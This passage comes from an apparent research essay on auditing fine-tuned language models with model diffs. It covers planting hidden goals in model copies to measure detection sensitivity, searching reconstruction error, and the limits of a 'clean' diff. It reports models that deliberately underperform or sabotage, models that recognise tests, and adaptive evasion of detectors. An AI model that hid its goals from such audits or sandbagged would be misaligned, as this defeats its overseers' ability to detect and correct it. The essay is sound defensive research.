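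The most realistic procedure is to repeat the original fine-tuning with demonstrations of the planted preference mixed in. If that costs too much, the auditor can add the preference to the finished model with a short extra fine-tune and compare the result with the reference model. That diff also includes the ordinary changes from the original fine-tuning, but the planted change is likely to be more concentrated than a goal acquired gradually, so this shortcut will tend to overstate the diff's sensitivity.

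The set also needs copies with harmless extra training, to measure false alarms, and whoever examines the diffs should not know which copies are which. Auditors will want to adjust their search as they learn from the planted changes, so they should tune it on some of them and measure its sensitivity on others. Anthropic similarly set aside 12 of the 56 AuditBench models for developing its tools.

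The number of planted goals limits what the auditor can claim. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, the search has to find 29 planted goals out of 29, since $0.9^{29}\approx 0.047$. For 95% sensitivity, it has to find 59 out of 59. These figures apply only to goals that resemble the planted ones, so success on thirty copies of the model that each favour a different supplier would be weak evidence that the search can find a goal of pleasing a grader.

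Planted copies also show where a search fails. The auditor knows how to make a copy display its preference, so they can use the attribution method of Dupre la Tour and Mossing to identify the latents responsible, then check where those latents rank in the ordinary diff. If the latents usually rank between 100th and 400th, an auditor who reads only the first fifty entries is stopping too early. Attribution cannot identify the latents behind an unknown goal in the audited model, because it needs examples of the bad behaviour.

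#### Layers, seeds and corpora

Running the diff several times raises sensitivity, but it also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose a crosscoder finds a particular latent in 40% of runs with different random starting points, roughly the rate for some of the narrower political latents in the comparison of Llama and Qwen. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five finds it is $1-0.6^5\approx 0.92$. But a false-alarm rate of 10% per run also grows, to $1-0.9^5\approx 0.41$ over five runs. The auditor therefore needs a second check, such as steering, before treating a latent as an alarm.

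Comparing the models at several layers helps detect changes in connections, and comparing them on several corpora helps detect behaviour that depends on the situation. The extra corpora should consist of tasks in which the model could act on a goal, because more random web text is a poor way to sample rare situations, as the earlier calculation for one text in a million showed. A larger dictionary can also split a change across more latents. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged theirs to about 114,000 latents, about six related latents, linked to different harmful behaviours, replaced the one or two that had dominated the diff. An auditor might see each of these as a minor change in tone and miss what they have in common.

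#### Searching the reconstruction error

A report on a clean diff should state how much of the activations the dictionary failed to reproduce. For Delta-Crosscoder, this was 20% to 28% of the variance, depending on the model organism. In Gemma, replacing only the reconstruction error closed much of the gap between the base and chat models, so a remainder of that size could contain a change of goals.

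*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a planted objective that turned up in the reconstruction error. The researchers audited a Mistral and a Qwen with a dictionary that came from neither model. They used small LoRA fine-tunes to plant three hidden objectives in each: promoting an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They fitted the dictionary's directions to each planted model on neutral text only, then trained a second SAE on the reconstruction error from conversations with and without the planted behaviour.

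The latents that the second SAE found were 5 to 22 times as active on the planted behaviour as on matched control conversations. Suppressing them while the model wrote reduced the rate of planted behaviour from 100% to zero without affecting the controls. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength.

An auditor who had read every latent in the original dictionary could have called these models clean. But the second SAE depended on conversations that displayed the objective, so the experiment does not show that an auditor without those conversations would have found the objective.

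A single error figure for the whole corpus can hide a rare failure, so the auditor should also report the error on texts where the planted copies act on their preference.

All of this assumes that nobody has trained the model against the diff. Rewarding a model for looking clean to a detector can teach it to hide a problem instead of removing it. Barez and colleagues call this risk adaptive evasion.

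### How to word the conclusion

Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state what they examined and limit their claims to it. For example, an auditor would report finding no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than report that the model has none. Barez and colleagues also describe a hypothetical safety team that examines 1,000 SAE latents chosen for their relevance to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team has missed latents that contribute to deception but have harmless-sounding descriptions.

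For the office assistant, the evidence could support a statement like this, with invented numbers:

> The auditor trained three crosscoders on each of three layers, using 200 million tokens of web text, chats and purchasing tasks. Steering with the 300 most changed latents did not alter which supplier the assistant favoured. The same search found 21 of 30 supplier preferences planted in copies of the assistant, and gave false alarms on 3 of 30 copies given harmless training. The crosscoders left 22% of the variance unexplained.

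A reader who started with a 10% probability that the assistant had acquired such a preference can use the statement to calculate a new probability of about 4%. The reader can also see that the search covered only preferences between suppliers.

Three broader conclusions do not follow.

A clean diff does not establish that the model's goals are unchanged. The search missed 9 of the 30 planted preferences, and ordinary training could produce a goal unlike any of the 30. Such a goal might also depend on a situation that the purchasing tasks did not include.

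An auditor cannot conclude from a clean diff that the model is aligned, because a model can become more dangerous without any change in its goals. Fine-tuning might weaken its refusals, give it false beliefs about medicine, or make it skilled enough to act on a tendency that used to be harmless. For example, an assistant that always preferred Acme but could not place orders becomes a problem when it learns to fill in order forms, and the diff would list only the new skill.

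A clean diff doesn't show that the reference model's goals were good, because a diff removes whatever the two models share. If the reference model already favoured Acme, so does the fine-tuned one, and the diff contains no trace of it. The choice of reference therefore determines which changes an auditor can see. In the sabotage experiment, two of the three saboteurs had misalignment scores much like those of the benign models. These models all came from the same internal variant of Sonnet 4.5, and all five scored clearly worse than the released version. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well aligned as the released one.

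An auditor can compare the model with an earlier reference, such as the version before any chat training. The diff then covers more of the model's history but lists many more changes. Even a pretrained model has tendencies that came from its data, and an auditor can tell whether those are good only by examining the reference model directly.

### One item of evidence among several

The argument for using clean diffs is that they miss different things from behavioural tests. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent rose while the behavioural score was still zero. A diff can also reveal something nobody thought to test, as with the copyright latent in GPT-OSS. Even a weak method can therefore be worth adding. If behavioural tests miss 40% of goal changes, a diff misses 70%, and the misses are independent, the two together miss only 28%.

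The benefit depends on that independence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines stacking many imperfect safety techniques so that one catches what another misses. If ten techniques always fail together, they protect no better than one. The paper concludes that a technique whose failures are unrelated to the others' can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. In the example, the diff and the behavioural tests together still miss 40% of goal changes if the diff catches only those that the tests already catch.

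The diff and the behavioural tests clearly share some failures. If both use the same prompts, both will miss the situations those prompts don't cover, and a model that recognises the prompts as tests may pass both. An auditor can reduce this overlap by using different text for each, or by also comparing the weights. The auditor can also measure the overlap by recording which planted copies each method misses.

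A clean diff could make an audit worse, because people may trust it more than they should. It comes from inside the model and looks like a direct reading of the model's aims, so a developer might do less behavioural testing, which works better. Suppose the behavioural tests catch 60% of goal changes and the diff, independently, catches 30%. Together they catch 72%. If the developer responds to a clean diff by cutting the behavioural tests until they catch only 40%, the two together catch 58%, less than the full tests alone.

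Past audits give little reason for confidence in any single method. Kocher and colleagues cite a game in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. New methods are still published without known error rates. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for hidden behaviour by examining how a model learns from examples of it, and acknowledges that the method's false negative and false positive rates are unknown.

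An auditor has good reason not to call a diff "clean" until someone has measured the sensitivity of the search, because the word may give false assurance. Until then, the auditor should leave the estimated probability of a goal change about where it was, and the developer should keep every behavioural test it would have run without the diff. Once the sensitivity has been measured, a clean diff can lower that estimate by as much as the measurement supports. An alarming latent is useful even without that measurement, because the auditor can test it directly by steering the model with it and observing the model's behaviour.
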